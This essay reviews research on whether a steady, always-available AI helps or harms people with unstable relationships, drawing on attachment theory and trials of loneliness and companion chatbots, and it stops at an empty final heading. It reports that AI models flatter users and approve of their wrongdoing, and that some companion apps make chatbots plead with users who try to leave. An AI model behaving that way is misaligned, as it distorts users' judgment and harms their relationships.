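# Does consistent AI behavior help or harm users with unstable relationships?

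## What consistency means and whose relationships are unstable

Many people now talk to chatbots such as ChatGPT for company or emotional support as well as for facts and work. Some people keep a companion chatbot, meaning one built or used for an ongoing personal relationship. Both kinds can reply at any hour in an even, patient tone. People whose relationships are volatile, few or hard to understand may not find that consistency anywhere else. It might help them learn to deal with other people, or it might replace other people, and researchers disagree about which is more likely.

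An AI is easy to talk to because it lacks a person's needs, moods and delays. The disagreement is hard to settle because this both attracts users and causes the worry. The young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of romances with AI companions, stayed partly because the companion was always there and they felt no guilt about burdening it. One was glad to escape "the anxiety of waiting for a reply". The Chinese women in *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) kept returning to an AI boyfriend on the app Soul mainly because its support was predictable, unlike people's. "I know he won't hurt me", said a participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) who had bad experiences of dating.

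A consistent AI may finally give someone with that history a chance to practice saying difficult things aloud. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, includes accounts of rehearsing for relationships with people. The accounts also suggest that users can come to judge slower and more demanding humans by the standard of a chatbot's responsiveness. Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote the *Science* commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026). In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry said of such friction: "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it." If she is right, an AI that shields users from other people's annoyance also keeps them from learning from it.

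More Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness than think they help. The Pew Research Center, a polling organization, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026. 39% said chatbots do more to hurt these people and 19% said they do more to help, according to *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). The poll measured opinion, and most respondents had probably never used a chatbot for loneliness.

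### How many people use AI for company

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults before they took part in a trial of warmer and colder chatbots (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among these users, 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and only 5% had used AI designed for companionship. The question of consistency therefore concerns general-purpose assistants at least as much as companion apps.

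American figures vary a good deal, mostly because pollsters count different things. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they do for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports a higher share for emotional support among younger adults, at one in five. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of internet-using US adults have social interactions with AI. That figure includes both people who chat with an AI for amusement and people who do so because they are lonely. Pew lists fun and entertainment separately, at 25%.

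Rates of use are higher among young people and people in distress. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so even if everyone without one had used an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) described a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI turned to it for help with their mental health, compared with almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

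Three of these figures are each about a third, but they are for different groups: UK adults, 15-to-22-year-olds in 16 countries, and adults who use generative AI.

### Five things "consistent" can mean

People who praise or fear a consistent AI often have different properties in mind. Five are worth separating:

- *Consistency of manner*: the AI keeps the same tone and character from one conversation to the next.
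- *Consistency of principle*: the AI applies the same values and standards every time, even when this leads to different replies.
- *Constant availability*: the AI answers at any hour, at once, and never tires.
- *Nonjudgment*: the AI does not criticize, reject or punish the user for what they say.
- *Continuity*: the AI stays recognizably the same through updates, and the user keeps access to it.

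An AI can apply the same principles every time and still give different answers. Suppose a user quarrels with a friend and asks the AI for comfort on Monday. By Friday she has drafted a cruel message to the friend, and she asks the AI to approve it. An AI guided by, say, care for the user and honesty about how her actions will affect others comforts her on Monday, but on Friday it tells her that the message will wound her friend and may end the friendship. An AI that always approves takes her side both times, so it would seem more consistent to anyone who compared only the replies.

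Fixed approval is close to what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, and it is common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The test set in an earlier version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that all 2,000 writers were in the wrong, but the models' responses cleared them in 51% of cases.

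Newer models have since replaced those 11, so the rates may have changed. The effect on people matters more for the Friday case. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. These figures come from ratings of intention on a seven-point scale, taken right after the chat, and the researchers did not check who later apologized.

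A companion experiment with written scenarios helps separate manner from approval. The researchers varied both whether the AI took the user's side and whether it sounded humanlike or machinelike, and approval had its effect in either style. An AI can therefore refuse or approve the Friday message whether its manner is warm or cold. Approval can also be hard to spot. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model never said the user was right, but it wrote that the actions seemed to come from a "genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

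Nonjudgment is the kind of consistency that people most easily confuse with approval. The Friday user may badly need a listener who won't recoil from her anger. An AI can be that listener by validating her feeling, which means telling her that it makes sense, without necessarily agreeing with her conclusion. It can say both "Anyone would be furious after that" and "don't send it". We would need evidence to know whether users hear the difference, and some will take any disagreement as rejection.

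Constant availability also matters in this example. If she writes the message at two in the morning, a human confidant is asleep and she has until breakfast to cool down, but the AI answers at once. An AI that applies good principles may stop her from sending something she would regret. If it always approves, its instant answer removes the delay that would have protected her.

Continuity depends more on the provider than on the conversation, because companies retrain models, retire them and change their rules. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) cites research on the companion apps Replika and Soulmate AI in which such changes caused users significant emotional harm. In the theoretical paper *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) add that a silent update can alter the relationship without the user learning that someone outside it made a decision. If the AI is less warm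 on Friday than on Monday, the user cannot tell whether her message or an update caused the change.

Fabes and colleagues also point out that an AI with memory adapts to its user, so by the 500th exchange it behaves differently than it did at the 10th. Some participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions became better at validating them over time. An AI could keep the same voice for a year while gradually relaxing its standards to tell the user what she likes to hear, and she would probably think it was getting to know her.

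Hardly any experiments vary one of the five kinds while holding the others constant. Cheng and colleagues varied agreement. Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship, which is mostly a matter of warmth. Neither study compared a steady AI with an erratic one, so neither result supports a conclusion about consistency in general.

### Whose relationships

The phrase "unstable relationships" best fits people with borderline personality disorder, where instability is part of the diagnosis. *Possible Role and Function of AI Conversational Agents in Dialectical Behavior Therapy* (Liljedahl, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the disorder as one of intense, unstable relationships in which the person swings between idealizing and devaluing others. It also involves an unstable sense of self, rapidly shifting emotions and a raised risk of self-harm and suicide. People with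 this diagnosis rarely find a listener that stays calm through the swings, and one that agrees with every swing could do them real damage.

Attachment anxiety is a lasting fear of rejection that leads a person to seek closeness and reassurance. The term comes from attachment theory, which explains adult bonds partly through early experiences of care. Everyone has the trait to some degree, and most people who score high on it have no psychiatric diagnosis. Their relationships may last for decades and still feel precarious to them. The participant who no longer had to wait anxiously for a reply may not have scored high on attachment anxiety, but described what an instant answer could mean to someone who does.

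Loneliness is the painful sense of having less or poorer company than one wants. It differs from being alone and need not involve a lack of social skill. One participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* valued the AI's attentiveness because they had lost their father, the one person who had understood them. Better social skills would not have made up for that loss. Circumstances also matter a lot. Gault reports that in Gallup's data, a notable characteristic of young people who had none of the kinds of friendship surveyed was the lack of a trusted adult outside the family.

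Socially anxious people fear that others will watch them and judge them badly. Many want company but avoid it. A nonjudgmental AI removes what they fear, which makes it equally inviting as a way to practice socializing and as a way to avoid people. Avoiding people this way can work as a safety behavior, an act that prevents a feared but unlikely outcome and so keeps the person from learning that it would not have happened.

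Autistic people belong on this list for a different reason. Their difficulty with others is often mutual, because non-autistic people misread them about as readily as they misread non-autistic people. Researchers call this the double empathy problem, and it leads to exclusion, though plenty of autistic people have stable, close relationships. An autistic participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* used to tell an AI companion about their family, who did not seem to understand autism, and the companion answered as though it had the same trouble at home. That is comforting, but it doesn't help the family understand. If the misunderstanding is mutual, training only the autistic person addresses half of it.

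Findings from one of these groups may not apply to another, because the same feature of an AI affects each group differently. An instant reply gives a lonely widower some company. It also spares an anxiously attached woman a wait she might have learned to tolerate, and gives a socially anxious student a reason to skip a party.

According to Liljedahl and colleagues, calling for support during an intense urge to self-harm is a skill when a patient cannot yet bear the emotion alone, but becomes a safety behavior once the same patient mainly wants to hear again that nothing bad will happen. If an act's meaning can change within one course of treatment, it can certainly differ between diagnoses. The groups also overlap, since a person can be autistic, socially anxious and lonely at once, so a study that recruits for one label will include some people who fit the others.

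However, when Cheng and colleagues adjusted for their participants' demographics, personality and attitudes toward AI, the effects of sycophancy barely changed. They conclude that anyone can be susceptible. That may be true of flattery, since most people like it. But their participants came from a broad population, and an average across them can hide a small group for whom the effect is much larger or reversed.

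### Telling skill-building from substitution

Skill-building means that a person deals better with people after using the AI. It requires transfer, which means using a skill practiced with an AI when dealing with real people. Substitution means that time, disclosure or care goes to the AI instead of to people. Both happen outside the app, so researchers have to measure them there.

To look for skill-building, a researcher could record whether the user starts more conversations, apologizes after quarrels, or keeps a friendship going through a disagreement, and could also ask the friend for their account. To look for substitution, the researcher could record how many hours the user spends with people, whom the user tells first when something goes wrong, and whether the user still shows up when a friend needs help.

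Users' enjoyment of the app does not help answer either question, and neither do their scores in its exercises. Users may love the app whether they are learning or withdrawing. In the experiments on sycophancy, participants rated the flattering AI's answers about 9% higher in quality, even though it made them less willing to resolve their quarrels.

*For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, a Scientific American article from the early years of companion apps, quotes Lynn Koegel, a Stanford researcher who works on chatbots for autistic people. Koegel applied the outside test, saying the goal should be for people "to be successful in real-life situations". Elías López, an autistic data analyst, reported something close to this in the same article. He practiced talking about autism with AI avatars, then told people openly, and they reacted quite differently from how he had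 feared. This is the right kind of outcome, but it is one man's account, and nobody knows what he would have done without the app.

The same gap affects claims of substitution. By her own account, one woman in *Fast-Food Intimacy* let the AI displace her human friends because it was "quicker and more convenient". For many others, time with the AI may replace something other than time with friends. Six in ten of Gallup's young respondents often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, and an AI that replaces scrolling takes no time away from friends. Skill-building and substitution can also occur together, as when someone rehearses a hard conversation with the AI, then has it for real, but still sees friends less than before.

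### What each kind of study can show

In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets which version of the AI, so if the groups differ by more than chance would produce, the version must be the cause. The result applies to what the researchers varied, the period they covered, and the people they recruited. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the AI's warmth, so they can say what effect warmth had. They also compared people who talked to the AI for a month with people who talked to it once, but those groups were not randomly assigned, and the researchers call that comparison non-causal.

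A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly. It can show whether a rise in someone's AI use comes before or after a rise in loneliness, which a single survey such as Gallup's cannot do. It cannot easily rule out that a third event, such as a breakup, caused both.

A quasi-experiment compares users affected by an event they did not choose, such as an outage or the sudden removal of a feature, with similar users who were not affected. The strength of the causal claim depends on how similar the two groups are. This design is especially suited to studying continuity because ethics boards would be reluctant to let researchers take away companions that people have grown attached to.

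Interview studies show what people notice and how they explain it, and they are often where researchers first spot a mechanism. They cannot show how common these experiences are or whether the AI caused them. The findings also depend on who was interviewed. Liljedahl and colleagues asked 17 Swedish psychologists who treat borderline personality disorder to imagine an AI that was not yet in use. No patients took part, so the answers are informed predictions about patients.

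## Whether a steady AI can make anxious people more secure

According to attachment theory, people have an innate drive to seek out someone dependable when they are frightened or upset. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed the theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. A child asks for comfort thousands of times and learns from the results whether to expect help from other people and whether they are worth helping. Bowlby called these expectations working models. *The Role of Communication in Romantic Attachment and Relationship Satisfaction*, a study of couples, reports that they tend to stay fairly stable into adulthood. After about two years together, a romantic partner becomes the main person someone turns to.

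Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist who worked with Bowlby, watched how infants reacted when a parent left the room and came back. Fraley's *Attachment through the Life Course* describes three patterns. Secure infants got upset, but went to the parent who returned and calmed down easily. Anxious-resistant infants, a fifth or fewer, were extremely distressed and hard to soothe, and seemed to want both to be comforted and to punish the parent for leaving. Avoidant infants, another fifth, kept away from the parent at the reunion. In 1987 the psychologists Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver argued that adult romances are attachments too. LibreTexts' *Attachment In Adulthood* summarizes their account, in which people gradually transfer their attachment needs from parents to friends and partners.

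De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four markers of an attachment:

- *Seeking closeness*: the person tries to stay near the attachment figure, physically or psychologically.
- *Distress at separation*: losing the figure, or a long absence, brings grief and longing.
- *Safe haven*: the person goes to the figure for comfort when upset.
- *Secure base*: the figure's support frees the person to explore and act independently.

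Someone could show the first three markers toward a chatbot every night and be no better at dealing with people. The secure base matters most for judging whether an AI helps, because it concerns what the person does away from the chatbot.

Attachment anxiety is thought to begin with inconsistent care. If a parent responds only some of the time, the child has reason to ask louder and keep asking. Psychologists call this hyperactivation, and *Partners' Relationship Mindfulness Promotes Better Daily Relationship Behaviours for Insecurely Attached Individuals* describes the adult version as an intensified effort to get a partner's attention. Suppose a woman's boyfriend has not answered her message for an hour. She texts again, checks whether he is online, and starts a quarrel that ends with him assuring her that he loves her. She feels better that night but does the same thing a few days later.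 Attachment avoidance, the other main form of insecurity, is discomfort with closeness and with depending on anyone.

### The hopeful argument

If erratic care makes people anxious, steady care might make them less so, and an AI can be steadier than any boyfriend. The argument has four premises:

1. Inconsistent responses keep a person insecure.
2. Consistent responses revise what the person expects.
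3. An AI can supply consistent responses.
4. The revised expectations carry over to people.

The argument works only if all four are true. If only the last one is false, the woman becomes calm with her chatbot but is still just as frightened when her boyfriend is late.

### Does inconsistency keep people insecure?

*Desperately Seeking Support* reports one of the few experiments that varied consistency itself. Participants believed that someone in another room could spare them an electric shock. Whenever a warning signal appeared, they pressed a button to ask for help. Some helpers stopped the shock every time, while others did so unpredictably. Brain recordings showed that participants paid more attention to the unreliable helpers. In a word-recognition task, participants also associated the unreliable helpers more strongly with attachment. But when asked directly, they rated the unreliable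 helpers worse.

So unpredictable help can make people more preoccupied with a helper they like less, a pattern that resembles many unhappy romances. But the experiment involved supposed strangers and the threat of a shock, so we can't tell from it whether unpredictable partners keep adults insecure for years.

The first premise is a plausible account of how anxiety starts, but removing inconsistency may not be enough to end the anxiety. Anxious people tend to interpret what happens to them in ways that sustain their insecurity, as Arriaga, Eller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Self-Efficacy and Declines Over Time in Attachment Anxiety During the Transition*. Someone who takes every late reply as a rejection can stay anxious even with a perfectly reliable partner.

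### What a steady partner changes

Psychologists use the term "partner buffering" for what one partner does to calm the other's distress, which may include comfort, advice or help so discreet that the other person hardly notices it. According to *Theoretical Boundary Conditions of Partner Buffering in Romantic Relationships*, people have to feel safe before they can grow, so momentary calm comes first and lasting change may follow. Buffering also seems to protect the relationship. In *A Dyadic Perspective of Felt Security*, feeling insecure lowered people's daily commitment less when their partner felt secure.

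Calming anxious people may not make them more secure. Arriaga and several other psychologists proposed the attachment security enhancement model, which treats calming people and making them secure as separate processes. In this model, reassurance eases people's immediate worry but does not change the low opinion of themselves that produces it. Anxious people should become more secure through experiences that make them feel capable and valued in their own right. Relying on a partner for all their security might even prolong their anxiety.

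Arriaga and colleagues tested the model on 137 American couples who were having their first child. Both partners filled in questionnaires six weeks before the due date and then every six months until the child was two. They rated how reassuring their partner was, how competent they felt as parents, and how anxious they were about relationships. At any given time, people who felt more reassured were less anxious. However, reassurance did not predict a fall in anxiety six months later. The estimate was zero, with a narrow margin of error. Feeling competent as a parent did predict a fall, but being close to the baby or having a partner who felt competent did not.

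The effect of feeling competent was small. A one-point rise on a five-point competence scale preceded a drop of 0.09 points on a seven-point anxiety scale, and the result was barely statistically significant. The study didn't manipulate how competent parents felt, so something else may have improved both their confidence and their security.

The finding about reassurance also has an important limit when applied to AI. To predict later anxiety, the researchers compared how reassured each parent felt at one survey with that parent's average over the two years. Parents who felt equally reassured every time therefore contributed nothing to the estimate, yet their partners are the kind an AI is supposed to resemble. The study found that an unusually reassuring half-year was not followed by lower anxiety, but it did not measure whether years of steady support make people more secure than years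 of patchy support.

An earlier study of 134 committed couples had similar results to the study of parents. In *Filling the Void*, Arriaga, Kumashiro and colleagues (2013) found that people who trusted their partner more were less anxious at the time. In the long run, though, anxiety fell among those who felt that their partner supported their personal goals, while trust predicted a fall in avoidance rather than anxiety. If this is right, an anxious woman gains more in the long run from a partner who takes her evening course seriously than from one who tells her every night that he won't leave. Both studies measured partners' existing behavior, and neither varied how predictable partners were.

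Some evidence suggests that people's sense of security can change without a partner. In security priming, people do exercises that bring to mind the feeling of being loved and safe. *Efficacy of an online attachment priming and mindfulness practice intervention for insomnia* reports a randomized trial of these exercises with university students. Attachment anxiety fell modestly in the priming group and about as much in a group that practiced mindfulness, but not in the control group. An online program may therefore lower attachment anxiety, though perhaps by calming people generally rather than giving them someone to rely on. The researchers compared each group with its own starting point, which is weaker evidence than a clear difference between groups.

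A user who feels more secure after a month with a chatbot may not stay that way. *Developmental processes across the first two years of parenthood* followed 162 first-time mothers under economic stress and found that their attachment styles were generally stable. The data best fit the idea that people have an enduring baseline and tend to return to it after a change.

Research on couples thus supports half of the second premise. Steady reassurance is associated with less anxiety at the time, but there is little evidence that reassurance alone reduces anxiety later. An AI avoids one problem couples have, because it doesn't tire of reassuring someone as a partner does. But a partner's fatigue also limits how often a person can seek reassurance. Because an AI is always available, the woman waiting for a text can ask it forty times in an evening whether her boyfriend still loves her and get a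 patient answer each time.

### Can people attach to an AI?

An AI can supply the consistent care in the third premise only if users experience it as someone to rely on. De Freitas, who works at Harvard Business School, argues that they do and that all four markers appear in people who use AI companions. De Freitas even calls these companions "hyper attachment" objects. They respond to what the user says, validate feelings, and seem to understand. Unlike most humans, they do all this at any hour and without judging. Pets are also available and don't judge, but they can't tell a person that her feelings are reasonable.

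The evidence for the first three markers is reasonably good among users of companion apps. In one small interview study that De Freitas cites, 14 Replika users talked to their companion daily, and some kept the app open while they worked. In a survey that De Freitas co-wrote, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Users also say they would mourn losing it, and talking to a companion can relieve loneliness for a while.

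By contrast, ChatGPT users in a similar survey consistently ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. Most UK adults who turn to AI for company or support use general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT, so "hyper attachment" may describe only a fairly small group of users well. People who choose a companion app may also have wanted a close bond from the start.

People who cannot rely on others may be especially likely to want a steady AI. De Freitas cites work by Keefer and colleagues (2012) on people's attachments to objects. These are more likely to form when those close to a person fail to provide security consistently. If the same is true of chatbots, anxiously attached people are among those most likely to bond with one. But an attachment can compensate for insecurity without repairing it, as when someone holds on to a treasured object for decades because her family is unreliable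 but learns nothing from it about whom to trust.

De Freitas considers the evidence for the secure base the most tentative of the four. In one six-week study, college students who used a wellness companion chatbot came to feel more connected to their university than students who got no app. The comparison group got nothing in its place, so a weekly phone call or a sports club might have done as much. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 18% had used AI companions to practice social interactions, but the survey did not measure whether they got any better at them. Neither study tested attachment anxiety or compared a steady AI with an unsteady one.

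The shock experiment complicates the idea that availability makes attachment stronger, because the unreliable helpers were the ones who held people's attention. A perfectly reliable AI might then inspire a calm attachment that leaves users free to think about other things, which would support the hopeful argument. People may also become strongly attached to AI companions partly because the companions are less steady than they look. Companies change them without warning, and some apps make them plead with users who try to leave.

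### Does the security reach people?

A person can feel secure with one partner without feeling secure in general. *Mind the Gap*, a study of how the two kinds of security are connected, reports that people who see their partner as responsive are especially likely to gain security with that partner. The review *Enhancing the "Broaden and Build" Cycle of Attachment Security in Adulthood* also connects a partner's availability in times of need with a sense of security within that relationship. So even between humans, the gain appears first in the relationship where the care was given. Extending that gain is harder when the care comes from an AI, because the user must apply what she learned with it to people, who are a different kind of being.

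How people use a chatbot may depend on their existing attachment style. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, interviewed seven undergraduates who were in romantic relationships and regularly used ChatGPT. The secure students used it alongside the people they relied on. One said it helped them organize their thoughts, but they would not let it replace talks with their girlfriend. The avoidant students used it to keep their partners at a distance during emotional moments. One admitted that they "might use the AI as a crutch" to avoid being vulnerable with another human.

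Among the couples in *Filling the Void*, avoidance fell over time in people who trusted their partner. The avoidant students were using ChatGPT to avoid situations where such trust could grow. But the student study had only seven participants, too few to establish a pattern, and they chose their own attachment style after a short briefing. None chose the anxious style, so the study provides no direct evidence about the anxious people the hopeful argument concerns.

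Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging accounts in *The AI Amplifier Effect*. They interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AIs, recruiting them mainly through the Chinese social media platform rednote. Several described the AI as a place to practice being vulnerable without the risk of rejection. One woman, who had earlier tested as anxiously attached, said after four months with her AI partner, "I believe my attachment style has become much healthier". Another participant said her relationship with her human partner improved once the AI had eased her stress.

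Such gains may carry over to some parts of a person's life but not others. A woman who had left a violent boyfriend built an AI with his personality, then gradually reshaped it into a supportive partner. She told Pang and colleagues that she had learned to stay calm when people complained to her at work. If her account is accurate, she carried a skill from the AI relationship into her job, but she does not seem to have regained trust in people. She preferred the AI partly because it was predictable, having lost hope in human relationships after her ex cheated on her. She also appears among the participants who tended to avoid social interaction.

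Eight of the 30 acknowledged that relying on the AI had made them want to engage less with friends and family. To explain the mixed results, Pang and colleagues propose that the AI amplifies whatever a user brings to it, whether that is a determination to heal or to hide. Interviews cannot distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that people who were already recovering or withdrawing continued to do so.

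The study recruited only people who were in an ongoing relationship with an AI and had posted about it at least ten times. This excluded people who had practiced on an AI and then left it for a human, who would be some of the clearest possible successes, as well as people who had quit because the AI made them worse. The interviews therefore cannot show how often such practice helps. There was also no comparison group, and the woman who felt more secure judged the change herself. The researchers belong to the same community as the participants, which encouraged frank answers, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have inclined them toward favorable interpretations.

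The best-documented carry-over is from one AI to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 users of AI companions to chat with a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants' views of their own companion strongly predicted their views of the new chatbot. Their views of the two differed at first but had begun to converge by the third week. The researchers did not test whether participants came to see people differently.

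### An AI with nothing to lose

Those results fit the main objection to the hopeful argument, which is that an AI that risks nothing may only teach people to trust AIs. A friend who drives across town at midnight gives up sleep and could have refused, so her coming is evidence of how much she cares. A chatbot answers everyone at midnight and gives up nothing to do it. A sensible person would learn from this that chatbots answer, but she would have no more reason than before to expect it of her friends. One participant in Pang and colleagues' study thought that loving an AI might be a way to avoid being hurt. With a human, she said, "you might get pricked, but true love happens in that moment".

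The best reply is that working models concern the self as well as other people. Although a chatbot's patience is poor evidence of how a boyfriend will behave, a user's own actions are good evidence of what she can do. Suppose the woman who keeps texting her boyfriend uses an AI to work out what she wants to say, and then tells him that his silences frighten her. He might apologize, or he might get angry and she might find that she can bear it. In either case, she has taken a risk and learned something from a person who was free to refuse her.

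This route also has the better evidence from couples, where anxiety fell among people who felt competent or whose partners supported their goals. It makes the hopeful argument more modest, because the AI no longer cures anxiety by being reliably kind. Its kindness helps if it leads the user to have the conversation with her boyfriend, but fails if it soothes her so well that she never has it. Consistent principles therefore matter more than constant availability, because the AI has to keep encouraging her to act even on evenings when she would rather hear that everything is fine.

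The reply still depends on a guess that encouragement from a machine can build the kind of confidence that makes people less anxious with each other. The parents in the American study gained that confidence by looking after a real child. One woman told Pang and colleagues that her AI had made her braver and more capable, and that she no longer needed to rely on "any men or friends". She was also one of the eight who had become less inclined to engage with friends and family. She may have become more secure or only found a more comfortable way to avoid people.

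## What trials show about chatbots and loneliness

Loneliness is easier to test than attachment. Researchers can give some people a chatbot, give others something else to do, and ask everyone how lonely they feel. Two teams did this and got results that seem to conflict. One found that a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a person did, while the other found that it helped no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. The results differ partly because the teams asked people about their loneliness at different times.

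A person may feel less lonely after talking to a chatbot and be just as lonely the next evening. A lasting fall in loneliness would mean feeling lonely less often, including on days without the app. To measure momentary relief, researchers ask people how they feel just before and just after a chat. To measure lasting change, they usually give people the UCLA Loneliness Scale at the start of a study and again weeks later. The full scale has 20 statements, such as "I lack companionship", and people mark how often they feel that way. Researchers can also use a few of its items to ask about the present moment, so two studies that both used the UCLA scale may have measured different things.

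### Relief after a chat

In one experiment from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), adults recruited online spent 15 minutes chatting with a friendly chatbot called Jessie, texting another participant, using YouTube, or doing nothing. Before and after, they rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a 100-point scale. Loneliness fell by about 7 points among those who talked to the chatbot and by a similar amount among those who texted a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became 5 points lonelier.

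The effects of talking to a chatbot and talking to a person may differ more than these averages suggest, because the analysis included only 54 people who knowingly talked to a chatbot and 46 who talked to a person. The person was also an anonymous stranger paid to take part. Even if talking to a chatbot helps as much as talking to such a stranger for 15 minutes, it might help much less than talking to a friend.

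In a longer experiment, people talked to the chatbot Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only rated their loneliness once a day. All seven days were completed by 314 people in the chatbot group and 362 in the control group. The chatbot group felt less lonely after every session, by about 6 points on average. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size each day after that.

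The drop in loneliness after each chat didn't build up over the week. People who had a chatbot seem to have arrived at each session about as lonely as people who had none. The chatbot group averaged 36.6 points for loneliness before their chats and 30.7 afterward, while the control group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups, and the researchers suggest this may be because a daily check-in can itself feel caring.

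In the working paper's abstract, the researchers wrote that the chatbot "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, instead reports that it "consistently provides momentary reductions in loneliness after use", a description that fits the data better.

To find out why the chats helped, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots that ran on the same model with different instructions. One was Jessie, one was a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses, and one could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with Jessie and by 2.1 after a chat with the assistant, but did not change significantly with the most limited bot. Participants also rated how heard they felt, using statements such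 as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". Jessie scored 71 out of 100 and the assistant scored 25.

In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through an intermediate step, feeling heard accounted for more than twice as much of Jessie's advantage as how well the chatbot handled the conversation. However, the researchers did not directly vary how heard people felt, so being in a better mood after the chat may have led people to rate the chatbot more generously.

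The researchers mostly varied the chatbot's warmth, along with its name and some labels on the screen. The formal assistant was as available as Jessie and kept an even tone, but it gave only about a quarter as much relief. Constant availability and a consistent manner therefore can't explain most of the relief Jessie gave.

### Two weeks with a chatbot or a fellow student

*Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether daily chats reduce loneliness over time. For two weeks, 296 students in their first semester of university each did one of three randomly assigned daily tasks. They texted another first-year student, texted a chatbot named Sam, or wrote a single sentence about their day. Everyone filled in the UCLA loneliness scale before the study and again on day 15.

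The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal friend. They instructed it to listen actively, validate feelings, take pleasure in good news and avoid judging. Sam was also constantly available and reliably supportive, so it had several of the qualities that people value in a consistent AI. But the trial compared Sam with other activities, not with a moody or unreliable version of Sam, so it did not test the effect of steadiness itself.

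Only the students who texted a peer became significantly less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% in both the Sam and journal groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. In the daily surveys, only students with a human partner felt less isolated and more positive than the journal writers (Barratt, 2026).

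Sam eased negative mood more than the journal did. Students also felt as close to Sam as other students felt to their human partners. It seems someone can feel close to a chatbot for two weeks, and feel less bad after talking to it, without becoming less lonely.

The researchers had a GPT model rate about 2,000 daily conversations to check whether Sam had been less caring in practice than in its instructions, which might explain the result. The model rated Sam as more empathetic and more engaged than the human partners, so the ratings give no reason to think that students would have become less lonely if Sam had sounded warmer. But Barratt points out that nobody can see how such a model arrives at its ratings. Sam also ran on a GPT model, so the rater may have given higher ratings to a style like its own.

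Li, the study's lead author, told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week. A third of the human pairs kept talking, compared with only 14% of the students with Sam, and 3% of the journal writers kept writing.

### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Unlike Sam, a research tool that few people would have chosen for themselves, Replika is a commercial companion app. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof. The analysis covered the 155 who finished, 78 in the Replika group and 77 in the games group.

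Participants filled in the full UCLA scale four times. They also answered questions about their social health, such as whether they felt they belonged in their community and how happy they were with their friendships. The two groups did not differ significantly on either measure at any point, so Replika showed no sign of helping or harming people's social lives overall.

However, the trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a small effect. In the first of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, loneliness dropped after a chat by only about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). This trial would probably have missed a lasting change of that size.

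The Replika group did score about half a point higher on a five-point scale of desire to connect after one week and again after two, but the difference had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a greater wish to connect with other people. However, participants reported whether they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", without specifying from whom. Using Replika may have encouraged them to seek company, or reminded them of what they lacked.

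People's own impressions of the effect were also unreliable. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their scores for social health were no better than anyone else's. This is a reason to be cautious about interview studies in which users credit an AI with improving their lives, including accounts from people who felt more secure after a romance with one.

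### Four weeks of ChatGPT

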